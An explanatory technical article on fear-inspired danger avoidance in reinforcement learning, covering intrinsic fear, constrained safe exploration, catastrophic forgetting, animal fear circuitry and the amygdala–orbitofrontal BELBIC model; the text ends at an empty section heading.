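# Fear-inspired danger avoidance in reinforcement learning

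## Why trial and error is dangerous, and what fear does in animals

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take, using rewards and punishments. Outside a simulator, some errors damage the machine or hurt people nearby. To avoid such errors, some researchers give agents an extra part, modelled on animal fear, that signals danger and steers the agent away from it. Designs range from neural networks that estimate the chance of an imminent crash to simple reflexes that override a robot's controls.

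A model car at Nagoya University shows the difficulty in a mild form. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) trained the one-tenth-scale car to race around a 13-metre indoor track with walls of flexible duct hose. The car had no map, only a laser rangefinder, a motion sensor and wheel encoders. Its driving policy did not initially treat walls as worse than open floor, so it drove into them. After each collision, a separate, hand-designed controller backed the car away, the onboard computer updated the networks, and the car set off again. Its scores rose substantially only after about 600 rounds, each ending in a collision or after 25 seconds of driving. Later in training, it lapped the track continuously.

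The hose is soft and the car is small, so crashes do little harm beyond wasting time. Honda and colleagues assume that the car can recover from every collision, and they leave irrecoverable failures to future work. Preventing those failures is the main reason to give an agent anything like fear.

### How a reinforcement learner works

The car's controller illustrates the standard vocabulary. A state is the information on which the agent bases its choice at a given moment. For the car it consists of the last three sets of sensor readings, sₜ = (oₜ₋₂, oₜ₋₁, oₜ). An action is one choice among the agent's options, here a pair of commands, aₜ = (speed, steering angle), which the car issues 20 times a second. The reward is a single number that follows each action, and the designer's formula for it defines the task:

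rₜ = vₜ₊₁ − 10 · cₜ · |vₜ|

Here v is the car's normalised speed, and c is 1 if the action causes a collision and 0 otherwise. Driving fast earns reward, and a crash brings a penalty of ten times the speed just before impact.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Learning aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

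Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The car uses 0.99, so a reward 100 steps (five seconds) away counts for about 37% of its full value.

Many algorithms keep a running estimate of the return that each action will bring. This estimate is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

In words, it is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, corrects the estimate after every step:

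Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is the highest Q-value among the actions available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the agent had estimated. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the Q-values, and the result is usually called a deep Q-network (DQN).

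In Q-learning, a crash is a single bad reward that lowers the Q-value of the last action before impact. The value of the action before that falls only if the crash also lowers the highest Q-value at the next step, because the update uses that value. If another option at that step has nearly as high a Q-value, the earlier action loses very little value. With one-step updates, the lower values spread back along the path one step at a time, so an agent may need many crashes before they reach a point where braking still helps.

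The agent must also try actions that it has not yet rated accurately. Under a common rule, it picks a random action with some small probability and the best-rated action otherwise. In a standard classroom exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 points for a fall. Q-learning correctly finds that the shortest route runs along the edge. But if the agent picks one action in ten at random, it keeps falling off, because Q-learning rates each action as if the best-rated action will always follow.

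### When later gains cancel early losses

The return adds gains and losses into a single number, so a large enough gain outweighs any finite loss. Suppose an action loses 10 points immediately but opens a route that gives 1 point on every later step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the route is worth 99 points, so the action's net return is 89. A harmless route that gives half a point per step is worth only 50. An ordinary learner therefore accepts the damage, which is the right choice if the damage is as minor as a scraped bumper.

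Experiments with the model car support this. Conventional training ends the episode at a collision, so the car earns nothing afterwards. Honda and colleagues instead counted the reward that the car earns after recovery, discounted by the time lost. Recovery in simulation took 38 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, 0.99³⁸ is about 0.68, so roughly two-thirds of the later value still counts after a crash. On a simulated copy of the track, the resulting policy collided in 3% of test runs, against 70% for the conventional method, although the improvement also depended on a second change that stabilised learning. A variant that treated recovery as instantaneous crashed in every run. Avoiding crashes was not enough to score well. A planning controller without any learning never crashed on this track because it stopped in front of the walls, and it scored 7.6, against 139.7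 for the best learned policy.

Adding up gains and losses goes wrong when the damage lasts. Mahajan and colleagues point out in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* that losses can build up beyond repair, or kill an animal before the later gains arrive. Even slight damage can last. The walking robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually wore holes in its feet during learning, which changed the body its policy was learning to control.

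Crashing is less of a problem when a robot's parts are cheap. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) had a drone fly into objects 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments. They labelled the camera images from just before each impact as bad and those from the start of each flight as good, then trained a network on them to judge whether flying straight ahead was safe. This was supervised learning, without a reward signal, but the drone still had to crash to provide examples of danger. They considered the cost of failure negligible because the drone's hull was cheap and easy to replace, but a full-size car that learned by crashing could injure or kill pedestrians.

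A bigger penalty doesn't prevent the agent's first crash either, because no Q-value reflects the penalty until the agent has received it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, add that a neural network can later forget the crash and repeat it. They define a catastrophe as a state that, according to the designer's prior knowledge, an optimal policy would rarely or never visit. A danger state is only a few steps from a catastrophe, but early enough for a warning to help. The distinction depends on conditions changing gradually, as when a car must pass through other states between being parked and being underwater.

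### Safety as a constraint

Safe exploration means keeping an agent safe during learning as well as after it. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) state that poor performance is tolerable while an agent learns, but safety has to hold in every training episode.

The usual formal tool is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and fixed probabilities for what follows each action. A CMDP adds a cost for each state and action, and a budget d, and the task becomes

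maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the policy's expected discounted reward and C its expected discounted cost. The Lagrangian method folds the two into one expression:

minimise over μ ≥ 0, maximise over π: J(π) − μ (C(π) − d)

The multiplier μ sets the penalty per unit of cost. It rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, so during training the constraint works as a penalty with a changing weight. The safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both tools, along with shields, which sit outside the learned policy and block or replace unsafe actions before the agent executes them.

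A CMDP does not by itself make exploration safe. The budget applies to expected cost, so a policy can meet it on average while some runs end badly. In the basic Lagrangian method, the penalty on cost also rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget. Wendl and colleagues require C(π) to stay within d for the policy used in every episode, and they prove that their algorithm achieves this with high probability under stated assumptions. The most important assumption is a cautious starting policy, which might come from old data or a simulator, so someone must supply knowledge of danger before the first episode. The algorithm switches back to that policy whenever the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, reaches the budget.

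### Fear in animals

Animals respond to innate threats without training. Mice, for example, freeze or run for shelter when a disc expands overhead, as the outline of a diving predator would. Experience can weaken this response. In the experiments of *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning*, mice that saw the disc over repeated sessions without being harmed froze less, hid for less time and explored more. A conditioned threat is a neutral cue that an animal has learned to fear through its link with harm. Laboratories often use a tone, as *PAG-dependent defensive strategy selection* explains, and typically follow it with a mild electric shock until the tone alone makes the animal freeze.

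In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, and the cue then triggers a fixed response, whether or not that response helps. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone may freeze at the tone even when pressing a lever would cancel the shock. In instrumental learning, an animal learns which actions bring good outcomes, such as pressing the lever. Q-learning is a form of instrumental learning. The two kinds of learning can conflict, since fear may drive an animal away from a place where careful action would bring it more reward.

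Mahajan and colleagues argue that having both may be an advantage, because a separate Pavlovian memory for punishment keeps a record of harm that later rewards cannot erase. A learner that combines rewards and punishments into a single sum has no such record. This is the strongest theoretical reason for building a fear module, meaning any separate part of an agent that signals danger and changes learning or action in response. However, an artificial agent may not need a separate part to get this benefit.

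The brain's defences vary with the distance of the threat. According to *Convergent direct and indirect cortical streams shape avoidance decisions in mice*, freezing and escape from close threats start mainly in areas below the cortex, while planned avoidance and risk assessment, which deal with threats that are not yet close, are thought to involve the cortex.

The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in each temporal lobe, is usually credited with linking cues to harm. *Fear Circuits in Panic Disorder* describes a pathway in which sensory signals pass through the thalamus, a relay station, to the lateral nucleus of the amygdala and then to its central nucleus. According to *Pleiotropic Effects of Grm7/GRM7 in Shaping Neurodevelopmental Pathways*, the central nucleus projects to the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the periaqueductal gray, which coordinate flight, freezing and defensive fighting.

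The periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, helps to organise defensive responses. Much of this circuitry is evolutionarily old, and animals can produce integrated defensive behaviour with no input from above the brainstem, according to *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*.

The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is usually described as restraining or redirecting responses that don't suit the situation. *Freeze for action* proposes that freezing is a brake, applied by the amygdala and periaqueductal gray while the animal prepares to act and released by connections between the frontal cortex and the amygdala.

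Kim, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats*, found signals running from the periaqueductal gray, a reflex centre, to the amygdala. The picture of an alarm that travels down from the amygdala to a reflex centre is therefore too simple. Engineers have nonetheless borrowed from it, including its learned alarm, slower regulator and underlying reflexes.

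In an artificial agent, the word "fear" names a function and does not imply a feeling. In the driving system of *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, fear is a number that combines the safety cost predicted by a learned simulator with the simulator's uncertainty. *The ecology of human fear* summarises the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's argument that even in biology, researchers should separate conscious fear from the defensive reactions that threats induce.

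The word "fear" covers very different mechanisms, so it helps to identify whether each one computes a probability of catastrophe, an expected cost, or a fixed reaction to a cue. The source of a module's information about danger also matters, because a module that learns only from the agent's own crashes cannot prevent the first one. Finally, a designer could always put a penalty in the reward instead, so it matters whether the module adds anything beyond what that penalty would achieve.

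## Intrinsic fear: a learned predictor of approaching catastrophe

Intrinsic fear is a learned penalty for coming close to a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues, who developed it between 2016 and 2018, added a second neural network to a DQN. This fear model, F, takes a state and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a catastrophe within the next few steps. The learning rule subtracts a multiple of that score from the value of any action that leads to the state. The designer only has to supply a way to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

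### Why a network goes back to old disasters

A DQN trains on random batches from a replay buffer, a store of its recent experiences. Early in training the agent crashes often, so the buffer holds many crashes. As the policy improves, crashes become rare, and safe experiences gradually replace the old crashes. Keeping every experience only delays the problem. If an agent has stored 1,000 dangerous steps among 10 million, only about one in 300 random batches of 32 contains a dangerous step.

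This would do no harm to a table of Q-values, because the entry for a cliff edge stays the same until the agent goes there again. A neural network has no separate entries. All its outputs depend on shared weights, so correcting the value of one state shifts the values of others. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, write the effect of a single training step as

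f′(x) − f(x) ≈ −α · L′(xₜ) · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(xₜ)⟩

Here f and f′ are the network's outputs before and after the step, xₜ is the training example, x is any other input, α is the step size, and L′ is the slope of the error. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at x. The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which is near zero when the two inputs rely on different weights. The output at x stays where it was only in that case. In one demonstration, Lan and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a sine curve and then corrected a single point. With ReLU, a standard activation function, the correction changed the curve everywhere.

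Such drift is most dangerous when the reward rises towards the catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues built a toy environment with this property, Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1, and starts each episode somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to s. If the player goes past either end, it falls and the episode ends. The simple solution is to climb and turn back before the top.

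A DQN soon found a good policy and avoided falling, but with further training it began always moving right, and the player fell repeatedly. A network trained almost entirely on safe positions can easily extrapolate that one more step uphill is even better. Lipton and colleagues describe the same problem with a hypothetical robot barber. Customers reward it for closer shaves, but those rewards give no indication that a shave slightly closer than the best one would cut them.

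### How the algorithm works

The algorithm keeps a danger buffer and a safe buffer of states in addition to the replay buffer. The designer chooses a fear radius k, the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm puts the last k states into the danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into the safe buffer. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all of its states go into the danger buffer.

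After every step, the algorithm trains the fear model on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. This is ordinary supervised classification. The algorithm also trains the Q-network, but towards a changed target:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the weight of the fear score. If s′ ends the episode, there is no later value to add, so the target becomes r − λ. Large fear factors made training unstable when they applied from the start, so the algorithm increases the weight linearly from 0 to λ over a set number of steps.

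Ordinary Q-learning would use the same target if the reward were r − λF(s′). Intrinsic fear is therefore a form of reward shaping in which the agent learns the shaping signal from its own crashes. Suppose that λ is 40, γ is 0.99 and the fear model returns 1 in each of the five states before a fall. If the agent walks through all five, the discounted penalties add up to about 196. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 100, which is too little to offset them.

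The agent also receives the penalty before it crashes, so the effect of the crash does not have to spread back through the value estimates one step at a time, as in plain Q-learning. From a single crash, the fear model learns that all k states leading up to it were dangerous, and it can generalize this to similar states that the agent has never visited.

The half-and-half batches deal with the forgetting. However rare crashes have become, half of what the fear model trains on still comes from the danger buffer. The Q-network may lose its own record of a cliff, but the fear model keeps lowering the target near the edge. (For the same reason, a fear can outlast the danger that caused it.)

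The labels are rough because they record what happened under the policy the agent was following at the time. A state five steps before a fall may have been safe if the agent had then turned back. Similar states can therefore end up in both buffers, and the fear model learns to give them a score in between.

### Why the score is not a probability

Lipton and colleagues describe the fear model as predicting the probability of imminent catastrophe. The half-and-half batches prevent this, because they make dangerous states look far more common than they are. Let p₁(s) be how often a state s occurs in the danger buffer and p₀(s) how often it occurs in the safe buffer. A perfectly trained fear model then returns

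F(s) = p₁(s) / (p₁(s) + p₀(s))

The actual probability also depends on the overall share of dangerous states, b:

P(s) = b·p₁(s) / (b·p₁(s) + (1 − b)·p₀(s))

Suppose that 1% of all states are dangerous and that some state is uninformative, meaning that it makes up the same share of both buffers. Its probability of being dangerous is then 1%, but the fear model returns 0.5 because each training batch draws equally from the two buffers. In general, if a fraction b of states is dangerous, this sampling multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − b)/b, which is 99 here.

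| Actual probability | Fear score F | Penalty at λ = 40 | Penalty if F were the actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 37 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 40 | 20 |

The score still ranks states correctly, so it works as an alarm, but a smaller λ cannot fix its scale because the inflation is uneven. A state with a 50% risk gets about twice the penalty its probability justifies, while a state with a 0.1% risk gets 90 times as much. The inflation also grows as the agent becomes safer. If dangerous states fall from 1% to 0.1% of experience, the factor multiplying the odds rises from 99 to 999.

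An inflated penalty can even make a crash attractive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 20 on every step adds up to 2,000 over a long episode, whereas a crash that ends the episode costs only 40. Phasing in the fear factor reduces this risk early in training, when the fear model has seen few examples and its scores are least reliable. A designer who wanted probabilities could also recover them from the score if b is known:

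P = bF / (bF + (1 − b)(1 − F))

### What the two theorems guarantee

Subtracting fear from the reward changes the task, so the best policy for the new task may be worse at the original one. Theorem 1 bounds the loss. Let η(π) be the average reward of a policy π in the original task, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let η_F(π) be its average after the subtraction of λF. Let π* be the best policy in the original task and π̃ the best policy in the fear-adjusted one. Assume that the fear model is accurate, and that π* spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states. Then

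η(π*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η_F(π̃) ≥ η_F(π*) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The first inequality holds because no policy beats π* in the original task, and the second holds because the fear penalty can only lower the reward. The third holds because no policy beats π̃ in the fear-adjusted task. The last holds because the fear score is at most 1 in danger states and 0 elsewhere, so π* loses at most λ per step during the share ε of its time that it spends in danger states. An agent that learns the best fear-adjusted policy therefore loses at most λε in average reward. If some optimal policy never enters a danger state, the agent loses nothing.

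With λ = 40 and a visit rate of 1%, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an average reward of 0.9 could fall to 0.5. With λ = 0.5 and the same visit rate, the loss is at most 0.005. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee for small fear factors but only a weak one for the large factor that Lipton and colleagues used in Adventure Seeker. The best policy in that environment also stays fairly high on the hill, so a low visit rate is harder to assume.

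The same reasoning shows that if the fear score is exactly 1 in danger states and 0 elsewhere, π̃ spends no more time in danger states than π* does. Otherwise π̃ would earn no more reward than π* and incur a larger penalty, so it would not be the best fear-adjusted policy. But both results concern the best possible policies, and a DQN is not guaranteed to find one. Both also require a score of 0 in safe states. If the score averaged 0.05 along the path of π*, the permitted loss at λ = 40 would be 2, which is more than the whole reward scale.

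Theorem 2 allows for errors in the fear model. It compares an agent that plans with a learned fear model against one that has the correct model. When both use the same discount factor, the loss in average reward is at most of the order of

λ · (d + log(1/δ)) / N

Here N is the number of labelled states in the training data, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures the classifier's flexibility as the size of the largest set of points that it can label in every possible way. The loss thus shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the agent collects more examples. Lipton and colleagues also let the agent plan over a shorter horizon than the task's, which can lower the bound when the fear model is poor.

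The proof uses a general bound on classifier error that has a constant of 3,200. For a classifier with a VC dimension of 100 and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the bound is about 3,200 × 103 / N, where N is the number of labelled states. Bringing it down to 1% takes about 33 million labelled states, and with λ = 40 that error rate still allows a loss of about 0.4. Classifiers usually have much lower error than such bounds, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing that the possible loss from classifier errors is proportional to λ.

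The theorem also assumes that the training examples come from the states the final policy visits. In practice, they come from earlier policies and from batches in which danger is artificially common. An extension in the appendix accounts for the changing policy by adding a term that grows with λ and with how much the visited states change between updates. Forgetting happens because the visited states change, so the guarantee is weakest in the conditions the method is meant for.

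### Experiments from 2016 to 2018

The experiments used small networks and early deep Q-learning, so they are now interesting mainly for the mechanism. The networks for the two toy tasks each had a single hidden layer of 128 units. For Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set the fear radius to 5 and the fear factor to 40, phased in over 1,000 steps. Five steps cover about 0.05 of the hill, which is enough room to turn back. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes, while the plain DQN kept falling periodically.

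Cart-Pole required a longer warning. In this standard task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up. It can fail in four ways, because the pole can fall to either side and the cart can leave the screen at either edge. A plain DQN settled into a constant failure rate.

Lipton and colleagues first tried a short fear radius on Cart-Pole. Some runs survived for millions of steps, while others failed many times. On the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger for exactly the five moves before each failure, when it was already too late to recover the pole. On the better runs, it often returned values between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mildly dangerous states from hopeless ones. They settled on a radius of 20, and agents with intrinsic fear then far outperformed the plain DQN. The right radius depends on how long the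 agent needs to recover, so the designer must know something about the task's physics or find the value by trial and error.

In the three Atari games, they counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward in all three, but the results differed in an important way:

- In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. Over a few thousand episodes of random exploration, the plain DQN never scored at all. The agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly, probably because the fear score gave it something to learn from before its first point.
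- In Asteroids, where the agent shoots rocks and must not collide with them, intrinsic fear also brought a clear improvement.
- In Seaquest, a diver shoots fish and must surface for oxygen. The agent with intrinsic fear scored much higher than the plain DQN but died about as often.

Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have found a way of playing in which deaths bring more reward. A finite fear penalty allows the agent to accept deaths in exchange for reward, just as an ordinary penalty does. The result also shows that a higher score in these games is not evidence of greater safety. The results on Freeway and Seaquest suggest that part of the benefit of intrinsic fear comes from faster learning, which has little to do with remembering disasters.

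Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy for forgetting, which was to sample catastrophic states more often when training the Q-network. It did no better than the plain DQN, and they concluded that the agent needs the notion of a danger zone. One likely reason the extra replay didn't help is that a fall in Adventure Seeker ends the episode without a negative reward. Replaying the fall teaches the network that the last step was bad, but doesn't directly teach it about the steps that led there.

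This comparison is incomplete because intrinsic fear adds both a lasting memory of disasters and a large penalty, while the plain DQN had neither and the replay variant had only the memory. A fairer baseline would have received a penalty of 40 for each fall. The same concern applies to later designs that turn fear into an internal reward, such as *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025).

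### Whether a large penalty is enough

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a large penalty on its own in the Atari game Pong. A catastrophe occurred whenever the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. The penalty was larger than the maximum reward the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid the area most of the time, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

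To find out why, they counted how often a trained agent attempted the forbidden move while a separate filter prevented it from succeeding. The agent attempted it in about 1.2% of episodes when it sampled its actions from the policy, and in 7.9% when it always took its most probable action, so the attempts were not only due to chance. When they stopped the learning instead, the rates fell to 0.3% with sampling and zero without it.

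Continued learning was therefore the main cause. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent used A3C, which learns from its latest experience without a replay buffer, so a DQN, which has one, might forget more slowly. Still, the result answers part of the objection to Lipton and colleagues' comparison. A penalty works only while the network retains what it learned from it, and an agent that avoids the penalized move stops receiving the penalty.

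Freezing the network after training would also stop the drift, but it would prevent further improvement. This is acceptable for an agent that has finished learning a game, but not for a robot whose surroundings change.

### What later work found about forgetting

More recent studies confirm that forgetting is common in deep reinforcement learning, although few of them measure disasters. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests for forgetting by training a learner on examples it generated itself. These examples contain nothing new, so if the learner's predictions change on average, it has lost information. By this measure, forgetting occurred in every deep learning setting tested, including a DQN on Cart-Pole, where it rose and fell with the network's prediction error.

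They also found that some forgetting is useful. In their regression experiments, networks trained most efficiently with a moderate amount of it, since a network that holds on to everything adapts slowly. This favours a separate fear model over a general cure. A designer can protect a small body of knowledge about danger and leave the Q-network free to discard outdated estimates. (In theory, a learner that updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference forgets nothing, but no large neural network does this.)

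The replay buffer hides much of the problem as long as it contains the right examples. Lan and colleagues trained DQNs on four small tasks with buffers of between 32 and 10,000 experiences. With ordinary activation functions, performance dropped sharply as the buffer shrank. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars learned a series of parking manoeuvres. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm with a replay buffer, retained the first manoeuvre after training on it ended at step 500,000, but started to lose it around step 1.25 million, as examples of it became scarce in the buffer. Two other algorithms, PPO and Drama, forgot soon after the first change of task. If an agent rarely crashes, examples of crashes become scarce in its buffer in the same way, even when its task doesn't change.

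Lan and colleagues propose a remedy inside the network itself. Their "elephant" activation function responds only to a narrow range of inputs:

Elephant(x) = h / (1 + |x/a|ᵈ)

The parameter h sets the height, a the width, and d the steepness of the sides. Dissimilar inputs then rely on largely different weights, so the dot product in the forgetting formula stays near zero. DQNs that used this function performed well even with very small buffers. The function also improved results on ten Atari games with a buffer of a million experiences, although the best width varied from about 0.1 in one game to 1.2 in another. A network whose corrections stay local forgets less, but what it learns about danger at one cliff also transfers less to a cliff that looks different.

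### When safety itself is forgotten

Agents trained with explicit safety rules may also forget how to follow them. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a series of household tasks next to a coffee mug that it must not tip over. They used constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected cost of each new policy. The rule about the mug never changed, yet violations spiked when the arm moved from a tap to a button. This first spike might only mean that the arm had never practised moving safely near the button. But violations spiked again when the arm returned to the button later, which suggests that it had forgotten how to move safely there.

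Coursey and colleagues then combined a penalty, which subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward, with elastic weight consolidation, which protects old knowledge by discouraging changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. Total safety costs in the mug tasks fell from about 69,000 to 25,000, with very large variation between runs and tasks. But success also fell from 85% to 14%, so the arm avoided accidents largely by not completing the tasks.

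On a simpler task, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the trade-off was milder. Costs fell from about 7,400 for an ordinary learner to 390, while reward fell by about a fifth. A variant that protected the weights that had led to safe behaviour, but did not penalise violations, reduced costs only to about 6,300.

Where the penalty is applied also matters. Adding the cost to the network's training loss, instead of subtracting it from the reward, raised costs again to about 6,400. The figures match those of the version with no cost penalty, probably because the added term did not depend on the policy's weights and so could not affect training. Intrinsic fear avoids this problem because it includes the fear score in the target for the Q-values.

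Even slight forgetting can make an agent much less safe. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained an agent to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained it on a lake with the holes in other places. When the agent returned to the first lake, it still chose safely in 88% of the states where a wrong move was possible. But the remaining errors lay on its usual route, and only 10% of its runs avoided the holes. Elastic weight consolidation raised the share of safe runs to 60%.

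Anisimov and colleagues reached 100% by calculating a range for each weight within which the policy provably stays safe on the first lake, and resetting any weight that leaves its range. The retrained agent also solved the second lake every time. This method gives a much stronger guarantee than a learned fear score can, but it requires a finite set of states and a rule that identifies every unsafe action in advance. Intrinsic fear needs only a way to recognise a catastrophe afterwards, so it might suit tasks in which no one can list the dangers.

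That modest requirement also sets the method's main limit. Intrinsic fear can make repeats of a known catastrophe rarer, but the agent has to experience each new kind at least once. The danger buffer starts empty, and the first crash fills it with examples of only one kind of accident. In Cart-Pole, an agent that has only ever dropped the pole to the right has no examples of the cart leaving the screen, so the fear model can predict that danger only if the network happens to represent the two situations similarly. Even in Adventure Seeker, where the hill has just two edges, agents needed up to 14 episodes before they stopped falling.

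## Amygdala–orbitofrontal learning models in control engineering

Intrinsic fear keeps a memory of past disasters by storing examples in a danger buffer. An older design keeps that memory in connection weights that can grow but never shrink. It comes from a small model of the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, which Morén and Balkenius presented in *A computational model of emotional learning in the amygdala* (2000). In 2004, Caro Lucas, Danial Shahmirzadi and Nima Sheikholeslami turned the model into a controller and named it BELBIC, for "brain emotional learning based intelligent controller". *Brain Emotional Learning-Based Prediction Model (For Long-Term Chaotic Prediction Applications)* (2016) describes BELBIC as the first practical controller based on emotion. Engineers mostly use it to hold a machine at a target value rather than to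 keep it away from disasters.

### How the model learns

The fullest account of the model is Morén's doctoral thesis, *Emotion and Learning* (2002). It follows a two-stage theory of learning in which an animal first learns how good or bad a cue is, then uses that evaluation to learn what to do. The model covers only the first stage.

Each cue i has a strength Sᵢ. An amygdala node multiplies it by a weight Vᵢ, and an orbitofrontal node multiplies it by a weight Wᵢ. The response E is the difference between the two totals:

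Aᵢ = SᵢVᵢ and Oᵢ = SᵢWᵢ

E = ΣAᵢ − ΣOᵢ

The amygdala also receives an extra input from the thalamus, equal to the strongest cue. This input represents the brain's shortcut around the cortex, which gives an animal a fast but coarse warning. The model doesn't represent timing, since every cue is a pulse lasting one step, so the shortcut only adds a coarse signal that something is present and doesn't make the warning faster.

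The amygdala weights change according to the rule

ΔVᵢ = α Sᵢ max(0, R − ΣAⱼ)

R is the strength of the reinforcer, which could be food or an electric shock, and α is a learning rate. If the reinforcer is stronger than the amygdala's total output, the weights of the cues present increase. If it is weaker or absent, the maximum is zero and the weights do not change. Without the maximum, this would be the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of conditioning in which surprise can raise or lower the weights. Morén justifies the one-way version by arguing that testing a learned reaction again is risky, especially if the reaction is negative, so an animal does better to assume that the reaction is valid everywhere until it has definite proof otherwise.

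The orbitofrontal weights can move both ways. Shahmirzadi (2005), in *Computational Modeling of the Brain Limbic System*, mainly follows the 2000 paper and gives the rule as

ΔWᵢ = β Sᵢ (E − R)

where β is a second learning rate. Inhibition grows when the response is stronger than the reinforcer and shrinks when it is weaker. Morén's thesis replaces this with a rule that has two cases:

ΔWᵢ = β Sᵢ [max(0, ΣAⱼ − R) − ΣOⱼ] if there is a reinforcer

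ΔWᵢ = β Sᵢ max(0, ΣAⱼ − ΣOⱼ) if there is none

The two versions differ mainly when a cue is new. Under the earlier rule, W becomes negative while the response is still too weak, so the part meant to inhibit the response temporarily strengthens it. The later rule keeps W at zero until there is something to inhibit.

### One cue, worked by hand

This example uses a single cue of strength 1 and omits the thalamic input, which would only duplicate the cue. Morén's simulations use α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and a starting weight V of 0.1. On the first trial with a reinforcer of 1, V rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18, to 0.28. Each further trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1, so V reaches 0.99 after 20 trials. W stays at zero under the later rule.

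When the reinforcer stops, the change in V is 0.2 × max(0, 0 − 0.99), which is zero. W rises by 0.4 × 0.99, or about 0.40, and the response falls to 0.59. Each further trial without the reinforcer reduces the remaining response by 40%.

| Stage | V | W | Response E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 trials with the reinforcer | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 20 trials with the reinforcer | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
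| Then 1 trial without it | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 3 trials without it | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 10 trials without it | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Then 1 trial with it again | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 5 trials with it again | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

After ten trials without the reinforcer, the response has nearly disappeared, but V has not changed. When the reinforcer returns, only the inhibition has to change, so the response passes 0.9 in 5 trials, compared with 10 the first time. Animals also relearn faster than they first learned, and Morén counts this match among the model's successes.

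The permanent weight V is the kind of lasting record of punishment that Mahajan and colleagues argued for, but it gives an agent limited protection. The model's output is E, which is close to zero after enough harmless trials, so an agent that acted on E would approach the old danger again. V would help only after the next harm, by halving the number of trials needed to relearn.

The weight V also stores the worst outcome so far rather than the average. If a shock follows the cue on every other trial, V still climbs towards 1, because it rises after each shock and never falls. W settles into a swing between about 0.38 and 0.63, so the response averages 0.5, the true average. A designer who cares about rare disasters may find the worst case more useful, but one false sensor reading would also raise V permanently.

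### Dangers the model misses

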